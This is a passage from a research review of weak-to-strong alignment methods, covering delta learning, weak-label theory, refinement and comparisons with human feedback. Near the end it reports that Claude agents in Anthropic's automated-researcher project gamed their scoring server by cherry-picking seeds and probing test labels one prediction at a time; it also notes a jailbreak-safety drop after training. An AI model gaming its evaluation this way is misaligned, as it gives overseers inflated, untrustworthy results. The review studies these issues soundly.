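Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used an early form of this idea in their ALMoST system. They had five versions of LLaMA, a family of unaligned models, answer each of 10,000 prompts. They assumed that answers were better when the model was larger and had more or better examples in its prompt. They gave the top rank to a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written example conversations, and the bottom rank to a 7-billion-parameter model with one ordinary example.

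This ranking was often wrong, and the errors made training unstable. Kim and colleagues therefore removed short or evasive answers that had ranked above longer ones. They also dropped any pair that a second model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, ranked the other way, which left about 13,000 pairs. Following the usual procedure, they then trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to pick the best of four answers for SFT, and ran reinforcement learning against it. Human raters comparing answers to 80 questions preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter model to Alpaca 55% of the time. ALMoST needed no new human rankings, but it still used a reward model, and its best answers came from a model larger than the student.

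Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, dropped the reward model and asked whether both answers in a preference pair could be weak. They hypothesize that a student can improve even when the chosen answer is no better than what the student would write itself, as long as the rejected answer is worse than the chosen one. SFT on the same chosen answers should not help and may do harm.

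"The Delta Learning Hypothesis" (Geng et al., 2025) removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. The model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

A more artificial test shows how this can happen. The researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4, as expected from imitation. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it used 81.1, and in some answers it made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on each side left it close to the original, at 6.1. The pairs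 that preferred three headings to two trained the model to use more headings, without setting a limit at three. A student can go beyond weak examples in this way, but if the direction is slightly wrong, it can also take that error to an extreme.

The researchers then tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and they paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. They trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers, so the chosen answers were no better than it could already write. DPO on these pairs raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small, but their direction fits the hypothesis.

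The large-scale test used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had published their data and methods. Its makers sampled answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every answer from a small model and used size alone to choose the winner. Averages over 11 benchmarks were:

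| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pair matched the original data, and generating its answers took about 6% as much computation. Using GPT-4o to label the same pairs gave a score of 62.9, which was no improvement on average. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time. With a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the weak pairs again performed about as well as the official data (55.0 against 54.8).

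The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about the same as the student but scored far higher on competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2), so part of the student's gain there came from a model that was stronger at the task. The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence that weaker models can help. On a test of school mathematics, the larger Llama model scored 75.7, slightly below the student's 76.0 before training, and the student reached 81.5 after training.

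SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from models stronger than the student. Even answers from a 72-billion-parameter model helped less than the best pairs whose chosen answers came from the 3-billion-parameter model. However, Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on strong data, so more of it may have added little.

Geng and colleagues also trained students on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired models' answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse, those in which the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to the 32-billion or 14-billion model's. In both, the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so DPO may have taught the student to avoid good behaviour.

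### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Two teachers label each input, and training pushes the student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse one's. If the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from inputs they label differently.

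Suppose the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 46% of inputs, and the better teacher is right in 28 of every 46 disagreements, or 61%. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers therefore moves it in the right direction on average, even though many individual updates are wrong. This can help even a student that is already right 80% of the time.

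For the exact condition, let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarities between the correct rule and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. A perfect model has a similarity of 1 and a model that guesses has 0. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_\Delta\rangle .$$

The left side is the useful signal. On the right, $e_0$ is the part of the student's normalised parameters that is unrelated to the correct rule, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. Their inner product is large when the contrast between the teachers would reinforce the student's existing errors. With a student at 80% accuracy and teachers at 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.10. If the student is at 95% instead, it falls to 0.007. The right side tends to shrink too, but more slowly, so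 weak contrasts should help less as the student gets better.

By the theorem, most pairs of teachers will work if the model has enough parameters, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the 80/70/60 case, at least 90% of pairs succeed with more than 2,000 dimensions. The assumption of randomness is the main concern, because language models that learned from much the same web text do not make random errors. If both teachers share a misconception with the student, the contrast between them does not correct it. If a fault is stronger in the larger teacher than in the smaller one, the student learns the fault from the contrast.

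Something like this may have happened in the paper's safety tests. Training on the best Qwen pair lowered the student's average on six of them from 93.2 to 85.5. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules), its score fell from 87.7 to 62.3. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.0 on that set and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 77.7, so the supposedly better teacher was less safe. The prompts may also have contributed, since training on the original Tülu 3 data also reduced the average, to 87.3. Either way, a rule that works for mathematics can rank responses wrongly for safety, and a developer who looked only at general benchmarks would miss the problem.

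### How well does the result hold up?

Later studies agree that pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model, but disagree about how reliably this works and what the stronger model learns.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model to prefer solutions from the 7-billion-parameter s1-7B to those from a 3-billion-parameter model. The Nemotron model did about as well as when they used DeepSeek-R1's solutions, sorted by whether the final answer was correct. SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the Nemotron model worse.

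Lee and colleagues then drew all the solutions from one model and varied which were correct. Every combination improved the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the *chosen* solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the student learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. But if pairs labelled backwards also help, some of the gain may have little to do with the labels. This question remains open because Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs did not help.

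In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined several contrasts. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on pairs from three model families, all weaker than the student, and merged the three sets of weight changes. Its average on reasoning tests rose by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than with the best single pair. Training on the datasets one after another left it worse than before. On tasks that required searching for information, DPO cut the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%, so the researchers had to switch to a method that includes some imitation of the chosen answers.

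The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the student can learn to tell the authors apart instead of learning what makes an answer good. Suppose the chosen model uses some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the chosen answer with accuracy

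$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model used bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone would identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models would not change this.

Curci and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They replaced those answers with ones from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. The original data raised the average benchmark score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. During training on the pairs, the student got much better at telling chosen from rejected answers but did no better on benchmarks, as one would expect if it had learned style. In one pair, 11 formatting features were enough to tell the two models' answers to mathematics problems apart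 almost perfectly. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four students tested, though much less than the judge's rankings did.

This conflicts with the results on Tülu 3, perhaps because the set-ups differed. Curci and colleagues used other model pairs and mostly smaller students. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the chosen answers came from models much larger than the student, so it was more a test of labelling by model size than of learning from weaker models. Length was also an obvious cue in their Qwen3 pairs, because the larger model wrote the longer answer about 82% of the time. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen answers were shorter on average. A developer could check for cues like these before training.

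At least one major open model has since adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its model family, describes a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning that relies on pairs of answers with a large contrast in quality. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but DPO on pairs of those answers and much poorer ones improved it. Qwen3 32B is a strong model, however, so Olmo 3 used the contrast without the weak teacher. According to Curci and colleagues, Olmo 3's developers also found that labels from a judge and labels based on model size complement each other.

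### Is an implicit reward still a reward model?

DPO, WSPO and delta learning don't use a reward model in the literal sense of a separately trained scorer. Without a scorer to train or run reinforcement learning against, they save a good deal of computation and engineering.

But Rafailov and colleagues' paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and they mean it fairly literally. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio between two models can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect which answer is preferred. WSPO keeps its two weak models in memory during training, and together they score any answer as a reward model would.

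Implicit rewards share the familiar problems of reward models. A student can satisfy an implicit reward without getting better, as in Curci and colleagues' experiments, or push it to absurdity, as the model with 81 headings did. DPO on a fixed set of pairs also doesn't score the student's new answers, as RLHF does. In ALMoST, the reward model picked the more helpful, harmless or honest of two answers 76% of the time, while the assistant trained against it did so 69% of the time.

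The methods differ more in where their standard of approval comes from. In WSPO it comes from the preference pairs used to align the weak model, which were labeled by people in one experiment and by an AI judge in another. Delta learning replaces those labels with the assumption that larger models write better answers, but developers had already trained the models it samples from in how an assistant should behave. These methods meet the proposal's condition that nobody trains a new reward model, but they still need a learned standard. Mistakes in that standard may be harder to find because it is spread across two models' probabilities or the way two models write.

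## Why can the stronger model end up better than its teacher?

In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the student did much better than the teacher it was trained to copy. The usual explanation is that a large model learns far more in pretraining than it shows, and that even flawed data from a weak teacher can bring some of this out. Good evidence supports this explanation, but most of it comes from tasks much simpler than writing an assistant's replies.

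### OpenAI's experiment with weak labels

Burns and colleagues named the effect *weak-to-strong generalization* in 2023. They fine-tuned a small base model, the weak teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger base model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger base model on correct labels. This copy's score, the *strong ceiling*, estimates how well the larger model can do with perfect supervision.

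The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 50% of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher recovers 0%. The measure doesn't depend on how wide the gap is, so a student at 61% also recovers 50% if the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%.

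All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers tested them on three families of tasks:

| Task | What the teacher supplied | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | A choice between two classes | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | An extra "confidence" term in the loss |
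| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra fine-tuning on text without labels |

Of these tasks, reward modelling is the closest to alignment, and it gave the worst results. A student that recovers a tenth of the gap judges replies only slightly better than its weak teacher. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that people can't supervise well.

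These teachers supplied labels rather than sampled answers. The chess task is closest to the proposal because the teacher wrote out its most probable move, but a chess move is very short and a puzzle has a correct solution.

The confidence term produced the largest improvement. It adds the student's own current verdict to the loss as a second label. Suppose the teacher marks a true statement as false, while the student thinks it is probably true. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student's probability of "true" towards zero. If the student's own verdict counts for half of the loss, training pushes that probability towards 50% instead, and if it counts for three quarters, towards 75%. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, presumably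 because their own verdicts were less reliable.

In chess, training the student directly on the teacher's labels worked well when the two models were close in size and badly when they were far apart. The researchers therefore added two models of intermediate size between them and trained each model in the chain on labels from the next smaller one. This helped the largest students most. The same method brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

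### Drawing out what the student already knows

Burns and colleagues expected the weak model's labels to draw out abilities the student already had, and one of their checks supports this. On seven language tasks, they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt of a base model that hadn't been fine-tuned. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples can't teach a model much about ethics or sentiment, so these models must have had most of the ability already.

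Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, put this idea into mathematical form. They treat a language model as a mixture of ways of answering, which they call concepts. When the model sees some examples and then a prompt $x$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x,\text{examples})=\sum_k P(y\mid x,k)\;P(k\mid \text{examples},x).$$

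The factor on the right is the choice of concept $k$, such as a helpful assistant or a quarrelsome forum, and the other is the model's skill at answering that way. On this account, alignment changes the choice, and the skill comes from pretraining.

A weak teacher can then get many facts wrong and still make the choice clear. Suppose the strong model starts undecided between assistant and forum, and each of the teacher's answers is three times as likely to come from an assistant as from a forum. After five answers, the odds in favour of the assistant are $3^5$, or 243 to 1. A wrong date in one answer hardly changes the odds, because forum posts contain wrong dates too.

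If choosing the behaviour is the hard part, pointing the model towards the right behaviour should be enough. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Well Begun is Half Done* without training the large model. They took the first 100 tokens of over 700 well-aligned answers and compared each opening with nine that a base model had written for the same prompt. The base model didn't assign the aligned openings especially high probability, but it tended to produce better answers when it continued from them. The rest of an aligned answer also became easier to predict as the model was given more of the answer, with the biggest change at the start.

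Their method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, has an aligned model with 3 billion parameters begin each answer. The large base model reads this draft and takes over once it finds the text predictable enough, which by default means an average probability of 0.8 over six tokens. With Llama-3.1-70B as the base model, the results were:

| Test | Base model alone | With a drafted opening |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless replies (wins against reference answers) | 58.1% | 97.1% |
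| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative) | 45.9% | 85.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected wins) | 2.5% | 23.7% |
| School mathematics | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Programming | 51.8% | 53.1% |

The large model kept its skill at mathematics and programming, as one would expect if the small model influenced only the choice of behaviour. However, the small model may have written more than the opening of some answers. A draft could run to 512 tokens, which was also the limit for a complete answer on the first two tests, so some answers may have been entirely its work. On AlpacaEval 2, where answers could be four times as long, Song and colleagues got better results when they made the large model wait longer before taking over. In another of their comparisons, a few carefully written examples in the prompt raised the base model's score on the first test to 84.2% without any small model, which also suggests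 that the base model needed little help to behave this way.

### Errors that are hard to copy

Elicitation explains where the better answers come from, but not why a student trained to copy its teacher would leave out the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to copy them.

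In an invented example, a student has learned in pretraining that ten wordings of a question mean the same thing, so it gives them all the same score between 0 and 1. The correct score is 1. Different wordings easily mislead the teacher, which gives 1 to seven of them and 0 to the other three. The student fits these labels best by giving 0.7 every time. If we count any score above 0.5 as a "yes", the student is right on all ten wordings, while its teacher was right on seven.

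Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. Write $t$ for the teacher's score, $s$ for the student's and $g$ for the correct one. Averaged over inputs,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-g)^2\big]}_{\text{student's error}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(t-g)^2\big]}_{\text{teacher's error}}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big]}_{\text{misfit}}.$$

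The *misfit* is the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. In the example, the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.21. The student's error is 0.09, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

To prove it, expand the teacher's error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t-g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(s-g)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g-s)(s-t)\big].$$

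Training makes $s$ the closest fit to the teacher among the functions the student can learn. If the last term were negative, moving $s$ slightly towards the correct function $g$ would bring it closer to the teacher, which is impossible. The last term is therefore zero or more, and dropping it gives the inequality.

This argument needs several assumptions. The student must be able to represent the correct function, and also any blend of two functions it can represent (mathematicians call such a set convex). It must also find the best possible fit to unlimited data. The blending condition holds if developers train only the last layer of the network, but in practice they usually train much more. If the student can only come close to the correct function, or sees a limited number of labels, the inequality becomes

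$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}+\varepsilon,$$

with a residual $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as the student and the dataset improve. In tests on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain closely tracked the misfit.

A lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct answers. If the teacher in the example gets only three of the ten wordings right, the student predicts 0.3 for each. Its squared error is still lower than the teacher's (0.49 against 0.70), but it answers "no" to all ten and gets them all wrong. If the teacher gets all ten wrong, the student can copy it perfectly, so there is no misfit and no improvement.

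Disagreement alone also doesn't make a student better than its teacher, since a student that answered at random would disagree often. The residual accounts for this. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived an explicit formula for the residual and dropped the assumptions about blending and about representing the correct function. They imagine repeating the experiment with many teachers, each trained on a different sample of data. The residual is zero when the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Such a student loses the quirks of its own teacher but keeps any mistake that all those teachers share.

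Xu and colleagues show that a large enough student reaches this average in a simple regression problem. They also find that the student is more likely to improve on its teacher when its predictions are more decisive, which fits the success of the confidence term. Their theorems, like the earlier one, deal with numerical scores and class probabilities, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when a student learns from whole written answers.

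### Why pretraining matters, and why training can go on too long

The ten-wordings example works because the student already knows which questions mean the same thing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens without such knowledge. In their mathematical model, the student must find a direction $v_*$ in a high-dimensional space. If the student's own direction $w$ starts out random, it makes no progress on a hard enough task, even with correct labels, because the signal is too weak relative to the noise. Pretraining helps by starting $w$ close enough to $v_*$ for the signal to outweigh the noise.

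Within that region, they proved that

$$\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{teacher}}(w),\,w-v_*\big\rangle\;\ge\;\mu\,\|w-v_*\|^2-\phi\,\|w-v_*\|.$$

The left side measures how strongly training on the teacher's labels pulls the student towards the correct direction. On the right side, $\mu$ describes the shape of the problem and $\phi$ is a bound on the teacher's bias. The right side is positive as long as the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from the correct direction, so training should help at first and then stall at about that distance. Doubling the teacher's bias doubles the distance, and more labels from the same teacher don't reduce it.

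Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints did not surpass their weak teachers but later ones did, and the change was abrupt enough that the researchers called it a phase transition. Success correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its internal activity, though many other abilities improve over the same period.

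A student can outperform its teacher even without pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studied this in linear models, using a penalty on large weights to keep them from fitting noise. A student with a suitable penalty could remove some of the teacher's noise and do better, but only if the teacher's penalty was below its best value. The paper also studied a case closer to language models, in which the student learns an easy, specialised feature from the teacher and keeps harder, more general ones from pretraining. For example, a small model might show a larger one what a polite refusal looks like, while the larger one already knows enough chemistry to recognise a disguised request for a poison.

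A strong model can use its knowledge in this way without knowing exactly which feature matters. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), the student is a small two-layer network learning to score answers. Pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature to a region with $s$ dimensions out of $d$, and scores from a weak specialist are enough for the student to find it. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, while a learner without the prior knowledge would need at least 10,000 or so.

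Awano and Suzuki also proved that the student keeps its features for other tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite those that resemble the target. Their comparison somewhat favours the weak teacher, because the student trains mainly on inputs relevant to the task, while ordinary fine-tuning in their model does not.

Even a well-prepared student can train for too long. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues saw students with much weaker teachers improve at first and then get worse. This happened before the students had seen every example once, so memorising repeated examples can't explain it. The students seem to have learned the general task early and the teacher's particular mistakes later. With unlimited data and training, a student should copy its teacher perfectly and so recover none of the performance gap.

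Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers wouldn't have in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. Stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels peaked captured only about a third of the possible gain on the language tasks. The confidence term reduced the problem by making the student less likely to copy the teacher's errors.

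### Having the student rewrite the answers

Another way to avoid the teacher's mistakes is to remove them from the data before training. Somerstep and colleagues have the strong model do this itself, in a method they call *refinement*. They put several of the weak teacher's questions and answers in its prompt, followed by a new question, and the strong model writes an answer in the same manner. They then fine-tune it on these new answers without the examples in the prompt, so that it learns to answer this way without them.

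In the main test, weak models taught GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate, which makes it easy to judge style separately from accuracy. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon answered in pirate style but named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given Falcon's other answers as examples, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

Plain fine-tuning on the weak answers taught the persona but made the strong model's answers much less accurate than before training. Weaker teachers did more damage. The researchers also tried versions of the two remedies from OpenAI's experiment. GPT-4o judged GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA on a scale from 1 to 10, with these results for a Llama 2 teacher with 7 billion parameters:

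| Method | Accuracy | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Training through an intermediate model | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Adding the student's own ordinary answers to the data (a stand-in for the confidence term) | 7.9 | 2.4 |

On two sets of mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions often made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse, while fine-tuning on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined solutions.

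In their theory, plain fine-tuning fails because both the weak teacher and the untrained student differ from the desired model, and a compromise between two biased models is generally biased too. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, because in their setting the student can represent the teacher's errors exactly. The best fit to the teacher's answers is then the teacher itself, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

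Refinement avoids this because the teacher's answers affect only which concept the student picks. The chance that the student picks the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, at a rate proportional to the square of the similarity between the teacher's way of doing the task and the correct way. If the similarity is halved, the student needs four times as many examples for the same confidence.

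Somerstep and colleagues also object to how Burns and colleagues measured success. In their view, a student has gained something only if it also beats the strong model given no weak supervision. A base model that doesn't reliably answer questions can pass this test more easily than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already a capable assistant. The student in Yuan and colleagues' experiment passed because it beat both its teacher and its own earlier score.

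A later paper from the same group, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, gives a less optimistic account of refinement. Without information about its teacher's typical errors, the strong model can mistake a flawed example of one behaviour for an example of another. If it infers the pirate persona only 90% of the time, a tenth of the rewritten answers will be in some other voice, and fine-tuning will teach the student that mixture. Rewriting answers to more questions doesn't correct the proportions.

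The paper also describes an idealised alternative that identifies the strong model's different ways of answering and keeps only the one that best matches the teacher. The researchers tested this on a persona task by sampling answers from GPT-4o-mini, sorting them into clusters, and fine-tuning the model on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. The model learned the persona with no loss of accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but transferred less of the persona, while plain fine-tuning made the model less accurate. However, two contrasting personas are easy to sort, and the researchers doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

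### Claude's search for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic used its own models to research the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tools for training models, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored their results. Each copy started from a different vague suggestion and chose its own experiments. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. The student's main task was to pick the better of two chat replies.

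Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Five days later, after 800 hours of combined work, the Claude agents had recovered 97%. The agents' search cost about $18,000.

Several of the methods use the student's own knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representations, for instance because similar examples had the same label, and recovered 75% of the gap. Another estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong and combined the teacher's labels with the base model's preferences, recovering 78%. A much simpler method trained first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then added the rest, and recovered 68%. These results fit the elicitation account well, since most of the improvement came from making better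 use of what the student already knew.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports how the two best methods did on new tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematical answers and 47% in checking code, about twice what the human-tuned methods recovered on code. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at checking code. This method relied heavily on the untrained student's guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

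The researchers then tried the method that combined labels with the base model's preferences on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data showing which replies people found helpful. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

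The 97% is probably too high as well. The agents could submit results as often as they liked, so some tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out the correct labels for test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the results on new tasks are better evidence than the 97%. As in OpenAI's experiment, the teacher supplied labels, so the search didn't test how well a student learns to write from a weak model's answers.

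In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the behaviour of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on a set of alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. The researchers had forbidden Sonnet 5 to distil its own alignment directly into Opus 4.8, so the weaker model designed the training rather than serving as the teacher.

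## Does it match human feedback, and how much human judgement remains?

A student can outperform its weak teacher and still be worse than the same model trained with human feedback. The most direct comparisons come from studies in which the weak model labels preference pairs instead of writing answers. Researchers train two copies of the student on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with the weak model's, so only the source of the labels differs.

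### Weak labels against human labels

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li split about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies, into two parts. They used the first part, with its human labels, to train OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, using SFT and DPO. On the second part, they hid the labels and had OPT-125M pick the reply with the higher implicit reward. They then trained a larger student with SFT on the replies OPT-125M picked and DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained an identical student on the second part with its original human labels.

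No person judged the students' answers. A separate reward model scored them, with these averages (higher is better):

| Who labelled the pairs | OPT-1.3B student | Mistral-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

Weak labels also did about as well as human labels, or better, with OPT students of up to 13 billion parameters and on a second task, summarising Reddit posts. But when Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random splits of the data, the average scores were 4.81 for weak labels and 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred those from students trained on weak labels about half the time. These results suggest that weak labels roughly match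 human labels but don't clearly outperform them.

The labeller's size hardly affected the student's score. Labels from models with 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave the OPT-1.3B student nearly the same score as labels from OPT-125M, and GPT-4's labels sometimes led to a lower one. GPT-4 worked only from a prompt, while the small models had trained on the crowdworkers' choices. When OPT-125M trained on only a sixteenth of those choices and labelled the remaining pairs, the student still came close to one trained on human labels.

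### When the weak model and people disagree

These results are surprising because OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One explanation is that the human labels were not much better by the reward model's standard. When the two disagreed, the reward model sided with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time. Disagreements made up 39.4% of the pairs, so switching from weak labels to human ones would improve, on balance, only

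$$0.394\times(0.557-0.443)\approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5% of the labels.

In one disagreement, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowdworker preferred a reply asking whether the user meant nutrients, while OPT-125M picked one suggesting kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The reward model scored OPT-125M's pick about twice as high as the crowdworker's.

OPT-125M's mistakes also seem to have fallen mostly on pairs where either reply would do. Tao and Li tested this by comparing its labels with human labels that they had reversed at random:

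| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Share that contradict people | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M's labels, all pairs | 39.4% | 4.84 |
| Human labels, some reversed at random | 39.4% | 3.91 |
| OPT-125M's labels, only where it disagreed with people | 100% | 4.01 |
| Human labels, all reversed, on randomly chosen pairs | 100% | 1.53 |

The student scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning, and it improved even when every label contradicted a person's judgement. Random errors did far more harm than the same number of errors by the weak model. The pairs on which OPT-125M and people disagreed were also hard for GPT-4. When the researchers asked it to judge each pair ten times, its more common verdict made up 66% of its votes on these pairs, compared with 84% on pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed.

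Tao and Li think this challenges the reward-modelling results of Burns and colleagues, whose students recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with human labels. On that measure, a labeller that is right 60.6% of the time looks poor, even if most of its errors do no harm. Tao and Li argue that the standard should be the quality of the final answers, because human labels are too noisy.

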